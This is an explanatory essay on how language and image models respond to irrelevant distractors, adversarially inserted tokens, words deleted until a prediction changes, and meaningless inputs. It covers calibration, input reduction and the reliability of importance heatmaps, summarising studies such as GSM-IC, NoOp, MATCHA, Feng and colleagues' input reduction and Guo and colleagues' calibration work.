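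Irrelevant sentences lowered the accuracy of standard models by up to 40.7 points, the drop for Qwen 2.5 3B on MSVAMP (from 53.7% to 13.0%). Two reasoning models, Qwen 3 4B and 8B, were more accurate throughout but still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points. They also wrote about five times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the standard models, roughly 3,100 per problem compared with 600. On MSVAMP, the irrelevant sentences nearly doubled the length of the 8B model's output, from 1,802 tokens to 3,534.

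Related-entity distractors caused the most errors. In one problem, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and packs the rest into bags of two, so the correct answer is 14 bags. The added sentences mention 50 lollipops on sale in a shop, 18 that belong to Jean's sister, and a friend who eats 3 a day. Gemma 3 12B treated the friend as irrelevant but added the shop's and the sister's lollipops to Jean's, and answered 48. Qwen 3 8B repeatedly revised which lollipops it counted as Jean's, then included the sister's but not the shop's and answered 23.

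Some of the reasoning models' failures are not clearly due to distraction. Al Nazi and colleagues capped the models' output at 7,168 tokens, and Qwen 3 8B reached the cap before answering a problem about a man's weekly walks. Much of its reasoning concerned a contradiction in the original wording, which gives two different distances for weekdays, rather than the walking times that the distractors added.

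Al Nazi and colleagues also trained models to write each problem as a graph, with every number labelled as relevant or as a distractor. A program then calculates the answer from the graph. With this training, Gemma 3 12B lost 12.0 to 14.4 points, slightly less than Qwen 3 8B, and used only about 360 tokens per problem. The labels themselves seem to help. On MSVAMP, a version trained with them solved 65.4% of the altered problems, compared with 60.4% for a version trained without them, although the two were almost equally accurate on the originals.

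None of these studies tested a frontier model of 2026, so they cannot show how large the effect is now. o1-preview's smaller loss on NoOp suggests that the effect may have shrunk, but that model dates from 2024. Al Nazi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, which solved 64.9% of the altered MGSM problems and 63.2% of the altered MSVAMP problems with step-by-step prompting. They give no results for it on the original Bengali problems, so we can't tell how many of its errors the distractors caused.

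### Whether a reader should ignore the sentence

All these tests assume that the model should ignore the added text. But people usually mention things for a reason, and most school problems contain only the numbers needed to solve them, so a reader could reasonably try to use every number. On this view, subtracting five kiwis is a guess about what the writer meant, perhaps that Oliver throws the small ones away.

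Some NoOp problems are especially open to this objection. In one, the question is how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate" some of both. The difference is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. The condition is part of the question, so a person might well assume it was meant to change the answer.

Another NoOp problem asks what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. This error is harder to excuse, because even a reader who thinks the price change must matter has no reason to charge last year's prices for a purchase made today.

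The off-topic sentences in GSM-IC are better evidence against the objection. A reader is unlikely to think that a neighbour's shoe size affects the price of a fairground ride, yet accuracy was still 14 points lower with off-topic sentences than on the original problems. The null-effect distractors in Bengali are also hard to interpret as relevant, because the text makes clear that the event did not happen or had no effect. Models still got between 27% and 86% of those problems wrong, although some of these errors would have occurred without the distractors.

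Shi and colleagues tested the objection more directly by adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, which recovers only about a quarter of the loss. A solved example that contained an irrelevant sentence helped about as much, raising accuracy to 76.8%.

Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each problem helped more, raising accuracy to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 attempts was correct. If the model had consistently treated every number as relevant, it should have repeated the same wrong calculation, so the variation suggests that it often had no settled interpretation.

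Examples did not help in the same way on NoOp. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved NoOp problems in the prompt, each showing that the extra statement should be ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. In a separate experiment, they used eight solved versions of the same question without the extra statement. Some models changed little, but a few weaker ones improved a great deal. If the objection were right, we would expect a clearer benefit from examples that show what the writer wants.

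Comparing models with people would be the most direct control. Jia and Liang did this for AddOneSent, which lowered people's scores far less than the models'. Shi and colleagues did not measure human accuracy on GSM-IC, but they cite psychology studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. People would therefore probably lose some accuracy too, and only a model's loss beyond theirs would point to a weakness specific to models. The convention that every number matters may explain much of the NoOp results, but it explains little of the harm from off-topic sentences.

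### Right answers with wrong reasoning

GSM-IC, NoOp and the Bengali test score only the final number, so they would miss cases where the distractor spoiled the model's reasoning but the answer was still right. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) search for such cases. Unlike the template tests, their method, MATCHA, adapts each altered question to the model under attack.

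They have the model give its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. The search then works as follows:

1. Insert random tokens at random places in the question, about one for every five tokens already there.
2. Use gradients to estimate which inserted tokens matter most and what to replace them with. The aim is to increase L = L_reasoning − λ × L_answer. The first term measures how far the altered question moves the model's predictions away from its original reasoning, and the second does the same for its original answer. The factor λ adjusts for their different lengths.
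3. Have a second language model reject any replacement that changes the meaning of the question.
4. Run the model on the new question. The search succeeds if the answer is still right but a third model, GPT-3.5, judges the reasoning to be wrong. It stops without success if the answer is now wrong. If the answer and the reasoning are both still right, repeat from step 2, up to five times.

In one example, Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. The search inserted several meaningless tokens, including "amps-bal". A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 still correctly answered 16, but its reasoning then treated "Amps-bal" as another person with 2 balloons and arrived at 18. A test that scored only the answer would mark this response correct.

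Such cases were fairly rare. Across three datasets, the average success rate ranged from 3.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 13.7% for Llama 3 8B, among questions the model had originally answered correctly. Some of the altered questions also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. On GSM8K, the search succeeded on 14.7% of Llama 3 8B's questions, compared with 10.0% for random tokens inserted without a search. The search also changed the answer itself on about 46% of those questions, so the answers were often not robust either, despite the paper's title.

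The reported successes may also include many false alarms. GPT-3.5's judgments of the reasoning matched human judgments only about 80% of the time, and an error rate of 20% is higher than any of the average success rates. Some insertions also damaged the question. In one problem, 4 boxes hold 48 doughnuts in total, and the task is to find how many are in each box. The search turned "48" into "4 preferred8". Mistral 7B gave the correct answer, 12, but justified it with 4 × 4 = 16 and then 16 / 4 = 12. This reasoning is wrong, but the altered problem no longer stated the total clearly.

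The result is also limited because the models gave their answers before their reasoning. Jiang and colleagues chose this order because a mistake in reasoning that comes first often carries through to the answer. But reasoning written after an answer cannot have produced it. The models also had to answer without working anything out, which is probably why they solved only 10% to 25% of the original GSM8K problems. The experiment therefore shows that a model may justify a correct answer badly, but not how often a model that reasons first reaches a correct answer through bad reasoning.

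## Deleting words until the prediction changes

Besides adding distractors, researchers can delete words that matter and check whether the model's answer changes. When most of a question is missing, a model should change its answer or at least become less confident. Feng and colleagues found that models often did neither. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments". The researchers then used a search to cut the question down to the single word "did". The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

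Deletion reveals undersensitivity only when it removes information needed to answer the question. People can also understand a question with a few words missing, so an unchanged answer after deleting "the" isn't a fault.

### Finding the words that matter

Feng and colleagues call their search input reduction, and it adapts earlier methods for explaining predictions. The simplest is leave-one-out, which deletes one word, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) measures the relative change in −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label. If deleting a word lowers P from 0.9 to 0.5, −log P rises from 0.105 to 0.693, so the word's importance is (0.693 − 0.105) / 0.105 = 5.6.

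They applied this measure to networks that rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. In the most accurate network, "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful" had the highest average importance. Other words had negative importance, meaning that the network did better without them. For example, deleting "revelatory" from the negative verdict "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" made the correct label more likely.

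Leave-one-out can miss important words when either of two words is enough to support the prediction. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "pathetic", the model's prediction may be just as negative when only one of the words is deleted. Both words would then seem unimportant, although deleting them together would change the prediction. Li and colleagues also studied groups of words, using reinforcement learning to train a program that finds the fewest words whose removal changes the prediction.

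*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) takes the opposite approach and looks for words that are enough to keep the prediction. It defines an anchor as a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, whatever the rest of the input contains. Koszut's slides on *Anchors* give the example "This movie is not bad". The method keeps "not bad" and varies the other words, producing sentences such as "This novel is not bad" and "This footage is not bad". If the model gives nearly all of them the same label, "not bad" is an anchor. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort using anchors than using explanations that give every word a weight.

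This method replaces the other words, so the model still receives complete sentences, whereas input reduction deletes words and soon produces text unlike anything in the model's training data.

### How input reduction works

Feng and colleagues' measure of importance is the drop in the model's confidence f in its original prediction y when a word xᵢ is deleted from the input x:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ).

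Explanations usually highlight the words with the highest values. Input reduction deletes the word with the lowest value and repeats:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its prediction y. The search never uses the correct answer.
2. Estimate the importance of every remaining word from the gradient.
3. Delete the least important word. Its importance may be negative, in which case the deletion should raise the model's confidence.
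4. Run the model again. If it still predicts y, go back to step 2. If the prediction has changed, restore the last word and stop.

The search recalculates importance after every deletion because the values can change. Once "dreadful" has gone, for example, "pathetic" may become essential.

On SQuAD, the search removes words only from the question, and the model must still return exactly the same span from the full passage. On SNLI, it shortens only the hypothesis, not the premise, and on VQA, it shortens only the question, not the image.

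To find even shorter inputs, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which may delete any of the k least important words at each step. The beam size is k = max(1, min(5, L − 3)), where L is the current length in words. This gives a beam size of 5 for inputs of eight or more words, 3 for six words, and 1 for four or fewer, which is the same as greedy search. Beams larger than 5 gave similar results.

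### The Broncos question

In one SQuAD passage, the Panthers prepared for the Super Bowl at a San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model correctly answered "Stanford University" to the question in the first row below. The model picks the span with the highest product of two probabilities, one for the word where the answer starts and one for the word where it ends.

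| Question | Start | End | Next word to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
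| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | – |

The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable, because it could then be about either team and the passage gives a different place for each. Yet the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in the question, and the model's confidence barely changed when it was deleted.

The next four deletions matter much less. A person who knew which team the question was about could do without "the", "for" and probably "Bowl". The last deletion removes real information again, because "Where" shows that the question asks for a place. This time the product of the model's two probabilities did fall, from 0.84 to 0.20, but the answer stayed the same, so the search accepted the deletion.

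Feng and colleagues' method therefore keeps deleting words even after a large loss of confidence. A rule that also required high confidence would have stopped at "Where did practice Super?" That question is still unanswerable, so the main finding here doesn't depend on the final step.

Leave-one-out would have exposed this problem, since it would have given "Broncos" a low score in the full question. Input reduction can also find cases where a necessary word seems important at first and becomes unimportant only after other words are deleted.

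### What people could still answer

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They showed the original inputs to one group of crowdworkers and the reduced inputs to another. In a separate test, they showed people each original input with two shortened versions of equal length, one from the search and one with words deleted at random, and asked which shortened version they preferred.

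| Task | Average reduced length | People's score on originals | People's score on reduced inputs | Preferred the search's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 words | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 words (all labels) | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | as above | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | as above | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 2.30 words | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

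The SQuAD scores are F1, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The model answered all of these examples correctly before and after the reduction, because the search rejects any deletion that changes the answer. Its confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence, since the models were never trained to give low confidence on such inputs.

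The evidence is clearest on SQuAD, where people's scores fell by almost 49 points. One question, "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?", became "Who the defeat the". The passage says the Broncos beat the Steelers in one round and the Patriots in the next, so a reader of the shortened question can't tell which team to name.

On SNLI, the reduced inputs often kept more meaning than their length suggests. If they contained no information about the correct label, people would choose each label at the same rate whatever the correct label was, and their accuracies on the three labels would add up to about 100%. They add up to 141%. In one example from the paper's appendix, the premise describes a man in a black shirt, and the search cut the hypothesis "the man is wearing a blue shirt" to "blue". A person could reasonably guess that this contradicts the premise. In another example,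 the premise is "trucks racing", and the search cut the hypothesis "there are vehicles" to "are", which leaves nothing to judge.

The small drop for neutral hypotheses, from 55.40% to 52.66%, is hard to interpret. People agreed with the official label only slightly more than half the time even when they saw the whole hypothesis, so agreement had little room to fall.

Deleting words can also change the correct label. The hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" contradicts a premise about a man and a woman dancing in the street. The search reduced the hypothesis to "dancing", which the premise supports, but the model still predicted a contradiction, with its confidence falling from 0.977 to 0.706. This prediction is definitely wrong, whereas the prediction for "are" was only confident without a reason.

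The comparison with random deletion is weaker evidence. People's choices were close to even on SQuAD and for two of the three SNLI labels, which suggests that the search's fragments made no more sense to them than random ones. But when both versions have only one or two words, people have little basis for a choice. If each figure rests on 200 independent choices, chance alone would usually keep the share preferring the search's version between 43% and 57%. The share was above that range on VQA and slightly below it for entailment, the third SNLI label. Feng and colleagues don't report how often the model kept its answer on the randomly shortened inputs, so it is unclear how much the answer depends on which words remain.

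The search also selected words to suit the model, not a human reader. A person could answer a very short version of the Broncos question too, such as "Broncos practice where?" So the human scores show that the remaining words are not the ones people need, but not that people need more words than the model does.

Feng and colleagues also tested the fragments on a second model with a different architecture. They gave it 50 reduced SNLI inputs for each label, all made with the first model. The second model made the same prediction as the first for 122 of the 150 (81.3%), compared with about a third expected from random guessing. The fragments therefore don't depend only on the peculiarities of one network. Some of this agreement is probably legitimate, because fragments like "blue" do point to the correct label. The rest may come from patterns in the training data that both models learned.

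### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a similar search with a stricter test of success. They look for a sufficient input subset, a small set of words that keeps the model's score above a chosen threshold while the method masks all the others. The search has three stages:

1. Mask one word at a time, always choosing the word whose loss lowers the score least, until no words remain. Record the order.
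2. Restore the words in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored words are the subset.
3. Mask this subset in the original text and search the remaining words for another one. Stop when the remaining words cannot reach the threshold.

Masking everything before restoring any words avoids stopping too early, since a score can fall below the threshold and recover after further deletions. In a test on handwritten digits, a network's confidence in a 9 did this, so a search that stopped at the first drop would have returned too many pixels. Input reduction stops when the prediction first changes, so it could also miss shorter inputs, although its beam search helps by trying several paths. The full search is slow, however, because finding the first subset in a text of 100 words requires 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 runs of the model.

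If a completely masked input already reaches the threshold, the method returns no subset, because no particular words account for the prediction. Input reduction doesn't check for such default predictions. An SNLI model has to choose one of three labels even when the hypothesis is almost empty, so a fragment may keep its label only because the model would choose that label anyway.

Deleting a word is also different from masking it. Carter and colleagues mask a word by replacing its embedding with the average embedding of the vocabulary. In their tests, deleting the word or replacing its embedding with zeros changed the predictions more. They took this as a sign that a gap or a row of zeros itself gives the model information, which a mask should not do.

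They tried the method on networks that predict a reviewer's ratings of a beer's aroma, appearance and feel in the mouth. For aroma, the median subset contained only 3.9% of the review's text, but many subsets looked sensible, such as "creme brulee brulee" or "grapefruit mango pineapple". Someone who saw only these words would also expect the reviewer to like the smell, so a prediction that depends on very few words is not a failure in itself. Reviewers often repeat their verdict in several places, whereas a SQuAD question may name the relevant team only once.

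One of the networks gave a high aroma score to other subsets, such as "delicious" or "very nice", that express approval but don't mention smell. Carter and colleagues concluded that this network was worse at separating praise for the aroma from praise for the taste or appearance.

They also ran the comparison in reverse, keeping only the sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant to the aroma. In one review, this lowered the network's score from 0.928 to 0.624, below the threshold of 0.85. The network had based part of its prediction on text that the annotators considered irrelevant.

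Subsets from one beer network were usually not enough for another with a different architecture to reach a high score. The 81.3% transfer on SNLI came from an easier test, in which the second model only had to choose the same label out of three, at any level of confidence.

### The same result with images

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* applies this search to pictures. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and kept only 5% of the pixels in each image, or about 51 of 1,024. A ResNet18 network classified 95.17% of the full images correctly and 94.76% of the reduced ones. Its average confidence was slightly higher on the reduced images.

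They included a control that the SNLI and SQuAD results lack. When they kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, ResNet18's accuracy fell to 10.08%, about the same as guessing, so its accuracy depended on which pixels were kept.

Four people tried to classify 100 of the reduced images, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues think people did better than random guessing because colour still helped them somewhat, as when blue suggests the sky behind an aeroplane.

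The pixels chosen for one network were usually not enough for another to classify the image correctly. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, classified only 25.8% of the reduced images correctly. Two other architectures classified 29.2% and 27.5% correctly.

But a new network can learn to use such pixels. When Carter and colleagues trained ResNet18 from scratch on reduced images, it reached 94.96% accuracy on reduced test images, compared with 51.27% when they used random pixels instead. They conclude that the pixels kept in the reduced images contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, and that the first network's confidence was not just a quirk.

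Another possible explanation for at least part of the 94.96% is that the positions of the remaining pixels reveal the label, whatever their colours. The search chose those pixels to support the first network's prediction, which was nearly always correct. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true one to avoid adding information about the true class when the first network was wrong, but this doesn't stop the positions from revealing the label when that network was right.

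They found similar behaviour on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Masking one pixel at a time would have taken too long, so they used gradients to rank the pixels and masked many at once. A network called Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of the image to reach 90% confidence. For a photograph of a pizza, the remaining pixels mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table. This suggests a clearer practical risk than scattered pixels do, since the network might mistake another round object on a table for a pizza.

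On CIFAR-10, the networks also needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on images they misclassified than on images they classified correctly. Lower overall confidence cannot explain this, because it would normally increase the number of pixels needed.

### Shortening prompts for language models

Recent work on language models deletes text mainly to save money or to find out which parts of a prompt have an effect. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) report removing an average of 65.3% of a prompt's characters while preserving the output. They tested a single example of 1,749 characters, shortening it separately for six open models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The 65.3% is the average of those twelve runs, which ranged from 38.4% to 87.3%.

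The example shows a model how to turn requests for a Python function into numbered conditions and a logical formula. Alfageeh and colleagues shortened it with delta debugging, an algorithm that programmers use to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug:

1. Split the text into two pieces and test whether either piece is enough by itself. If so, discard the rest and start again with that piece.
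2. If not, test whether the text still works without one of the pieces. If so, delete that piece and continue.
3. If neither works, split the text into twice as many pieces and repeat.
4. Stop when the pieces are as small as they can be and the text no longer works without any one of them.

In this method, the text counts as working if the model produces the same formulas as before for two test cases, and does so again when the program repeats the test. Unlike input reduction, the method needs no gradients or probabilities.

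Even so, the shortened examples did not always reproduce the original output when Alfageeh and colleagues ran each one ten more times. At temperature 0, four of the six models reproduced it every time, and at 0.5 only three did. One model that failed at temperature 0 left out a required formula in nine of its ten runs.

This experiment also differs from input reduction because the search shortened only the worked example. The models still received both test requests in full. The search removed 72.6% of the characters in notes on how the example's second request differed from its first, and 42.6% of those in labels such as "P1". The remaining text often still showed the required format. A person might also manage with it, but Alfageeh and colleagues didn't test this. The results are better evidence that the example was repetitive than that the models ignored necessary information.

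The shortest versions may still depend on quirks of a particular model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 needed only about 29 tokens at temperature 0, but other models given those tokens reproduced the original output less than half the time. Gemma 2 9B kept about 90 tokens, and the other five models averaged 96.7% accuracy with its version. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 pairs of different models produced valid output, and those 22 averaged 78.1% accuracy. If the eight failures count as zero, the average is about 57%.

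In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models shorten 60 prompts by rewriting them, so the shorter versions could include new words. The original prompts, also written by language models, were open-ended questions with background details and averaged 128 words. The shortest versions, made with Llama 3.1 8B, were about 4% of the original length, or roughly five words. Juston and colleagues compared the answers to the long and short prompts using BERTScore, which measures similarity with embeddings, and got an average of 0.89.

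Five words probably can't preserve the details of a 128-word question. Another method from Juston and colleagues kept 22% of the length with the same model and also scored 0.89, so a fivefold difference in length hardly changed the score. They give no score for answers to unrelated prompts, which would show whether 0.89 is high, and they didn't check whether the answers were correct. A general essay on the right topic might score well even if it ignored the questioner's circumstances.

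*CAVEWOMAN* does measure correctness. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11,465 questions from five benchmarks. They didn't search for harmless deletions. They removed whole classes of words by a fixed rule, in four increasingly strict steps. Applied to the Broncos question, the rule would give:

- without articles, prepositions and similar words: "Where did Broncos practice Super Bowl?"
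- with only nouns, verbs and numbers: "did Broncos practice Super Bowl"
- with only nouns and numbers: "Broncos Super Bowl"

The strictest step also cuts the text after 15 tokens, which makes no difference to such a short question.

A person could easily answer the first version and probably work out the second. In the third, it is unclear whether the question is about where the team practised or where it stayed, and the passage names a different place for each. Adeyemi and colleagues found that accuracy fell after even the mildest step and fell much further at the stricter ones, in some cases to below 10%. The mildest deletions didn't save money on most of the commercial models. GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens per question but wrote 18 more in reply, which raised the average cost by 15.4%. GPT-4o was the exception, with costs 2.6% lower.

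Part of the loss of accuracy may instead come from the limit on reply length, which Adeyemi and colleagues also lowered at each step, from 400 tokens for the full question to 20 at the strictest step. Twenty tokens leave little room to work through an arithmetic problem, even if the question contains everything needed to solve it.

These results are compatible with those of Feng and colleagues. Deleting words by a fixed rule shows the effect of a typical deletion, while input reduction searches for deletions that leave the answer unchanged. A model could do badly on most shortened questions and still give its original answer to some meaningless fragment of each one. Lower accuracy also doesn't show whether a model responded sensibly to the missing information, because it would lose accuracy whether it guessed confidently or replied that the question was unclear.

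## Confidence on meaningless inputs and its effect on explanations

The question "did" contains almost no information, yet Feng and colleagues' SQuAD model answered it with a confidence of 0.91. Part of the reason is how a classifier produces probabilities. It computes a score for each possible label, then converts the scores with the softmax function:

P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where zₖ is the score for label k and the sum runs over all labels. The probabilities always add up to 1. An SNLI model therefore has to divide all its probability among entailment, contradiction and neutral, even if the hypothesis is only "are". A SQuAD model divides it among the words of the passage, once for the start of the answer and once for the end. Neither model has a label for an input that makes no sense.

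Softmax allows a model to be uncertain. Three equal scores would give each label a probability of 1/3, which would be a sensible response to nonsense. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 104, 100 and 100 give the top label the same 96% as scores of 4, 0 and 0.

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to score all answers equally when the input is nonsense. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of −log P over the training examples, where P is the probability the model gives the correct label. In SQuAD and SNLI, those examples are complete questions and sentences that people wrote. If the model became more confident on the one-word question "did" without changing its predictions on the training examples, the training loss would stay the same. Feng and colleagues think their results come mainly from this lack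 of training in uncertainty, rather than from patterns in how people wrote the datasets.

### Rubbish examples in image recognition

This account explains why a model's confidence on a fragment could be almost anything, but not why it is so often high. Image recognition researchers had already encountered the same puzzle. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, discuss "rubbish" inputs, which a person would not put in any of the available classes. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever a network gave any digit a probability above 50%.

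| Network | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier with softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 0% | – |

Separate outputs allow a network to give every digit a low probability. They reduced the errors by about 30 points, but most of the noise images still fooled the network, so softmax explains only part of the problem. The RBF network made no errors because it can assign high confidence only to images close to a pattern it has learned. The same property makes it generalise poorly to real digits.

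Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the high confidence to linearity. In a linear classifier, doubling the input doubles the differences between the scores, apart from any constant terms. If three labels have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the top label gets 79% confidence, and doubling the scores raises this to 96%. An input far from the training data can therefore receive more confidence than any real example. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of deep network, one that is linear in pieces, almost always produces such high confidence far from the data.

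Linearity is more controversial as an explanation for errors caused by tiny changes to an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that cause those errors. This finding is about inputs close to real images, so it doesn't refute the argument about inputs far from them.

Distance from the training data poorly explains the model's confidence on the shortened input "did". Deleting words doesn't make the input larger, and the model has seen the remaining words many times. Feng and colleagues use the linearity argument, but they point out that their shortened inputs differ only slightly from valid ones, whereas noise images are far from any training image.

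Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) provide a closer parallel in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their program made random changes to images and kept those that raised a network's confidence in a chosen class. In fewer than 50 rounds, it produced images that looked nothing like digits but that a digit-recognition network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. With a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the program often produced patterns with a recognisable feature of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water.

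Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model can classify an image confidently from only the features that distinguish its class from the others, even if the rest of the object is missing. A shortened question may work in a similar way. In the passage about the Broncos, "practice" distinguishes the places where the teams trained from the hotels where they stayed. That may be enough to raise the score of "Stanford University", even though the word doesn't show which team the question is about.

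Adding an extra label for nonsense can reduce a model's confidence on some meaningless inputs, but others can still fool it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a particular kind of extra class stops confidence from becoming arbitrarily high on distant inputs. But the guarantee provides little information about inputs close to real ones. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit network with a class for fooling images, but even after many rounds of retraining, their program could still find new images that fooled it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to make no errors on random noise, but it still failed on noise that they had adjusted using its gradient.

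### Why better calibration doesn't solve the problem

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 times out of 100 when its confidence is 0.8. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

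where nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with an average confidence of 0.9 but gets only 75% right, and another 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, compared with 4.85% for a much smaller and older design. One likely cause is that likelihood training keeps rewarding higher confidence after the model has learned the right answer. If the correct label's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010 even though the predicted label doesn't change. Late in the training of a similar network, Guo and colleagues found that the loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, which means the network's probabilities were becoming less reliable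 even as its predictions improved.

If this late overfitting caused the results of input reduction, inputs should be harder to reduce to nonsense with an earlier version of the model. Feng and colleagues tested this by running the search on versions of their SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data. The earlier versions gave similar results, so late overfitting can't be the whole cause. But even the earliest version had seen every training example once, so overconfidence could have developed during the first pass.

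Guo and colleagues' preferred remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same positive number T before the softmax. They choose T to bring the model's confidence close to its accuracy on examples held back from training. This lowered the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Feng and colleagues argue that this would not fix particular inputs such as "did", because T depends on the model's confidence across all the held-back examples. Suppose a full question produces scores of 3, 0 and 0, and a meaningless fragment produces 4, 0 and 0. The model's confidence is 91% on the question and 96% on the fragment. With T = 2, these fall to 69% and 79%, so the model is still more confident about the fragment. Dividing the scores by T also never changes which label scores highest, so the model would still give the same answer to "did".

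The held-back examples are normally complete questions, so a model could be perfectly calibrated on SQuAD and still be far too confident about fragments. Adding fragments to the held-back set wouldn't solve this, because a single T would have to suit both kinds of input. A value large enough to correct the model's confidence on fragments could make it underconfident about real questions.

### When a word's importance suddenly changes

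Many explanations of a model's prediction are heatmaps that colour each word by its importance. Feng and colleagues found that a heatmap can change drastically after the search deletes a word that hardly affects the prediction. They call this second-order sensitivity, which is how much the importance values change when the input changes slightly. First-order sensitivity is how much the output changes.

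One example uses a passage about a contest in which QuickBooks, a software brand, gave a coffee company a free television commercial. The question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The search first deleted "contest". In the remaining question, leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word and "QuickBooks" as the least important. The search then deleted "QuickBooks", and "advertisement" became the least important word.

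This can happen when the effects of two words depend on each other. As an invented example, suppose a model's confidence is 0.90 with both words, 0.89 without "QuickBooks", 0.40 without "advertisement" and 0.88 without either. In the full question, the importance of "QuickBooks" is 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01 and that of "advertisement" is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. After "QuickBooks" is removed, the importance of "advertisement" is only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01.

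The heatmap in this example correctly shows the effect of deleting one word from the full question. But people may read it as a list of separate contributions that add up to the prediction, which would be right only for a model that sums a weighted value for each word. They would then expect "advertisement" to stay important after an apparently irrelevant word is removed. A heatmap can therefore look reasonable and still give a poor idea of how the model would respond to a slightly different question.

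The low importance value after the second deletion may be reasonable, because the passage mentions only one winner and a person could answer "What company won?" without knowing about the advertisement. The high value just before it is harder to explain. Feng and colleagues illustrate the effect with this one question and don't measure how common it is.

### Whether shortened inputs are a fair test

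Welbl and colleagues object that shortened inputs are usually unnatural, so it is unclear how a model should respond. A SQuAD model has to return some span even for "did", which has no correct answer. Its behaviour on such an input may also reveal little about how it reads real questions. Welbl and colleagues therefore tested models on complete questions with a different meaning.

The same objection applies to any explanation that relies on deleting words. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) start from an earlier version of the objection, which is that a drop in accuracy after a deletion could be caused by either the missing information or the unfamiliar input. They reply that for a given trained model there is no ambiguity, because the deletion changed the prediction.

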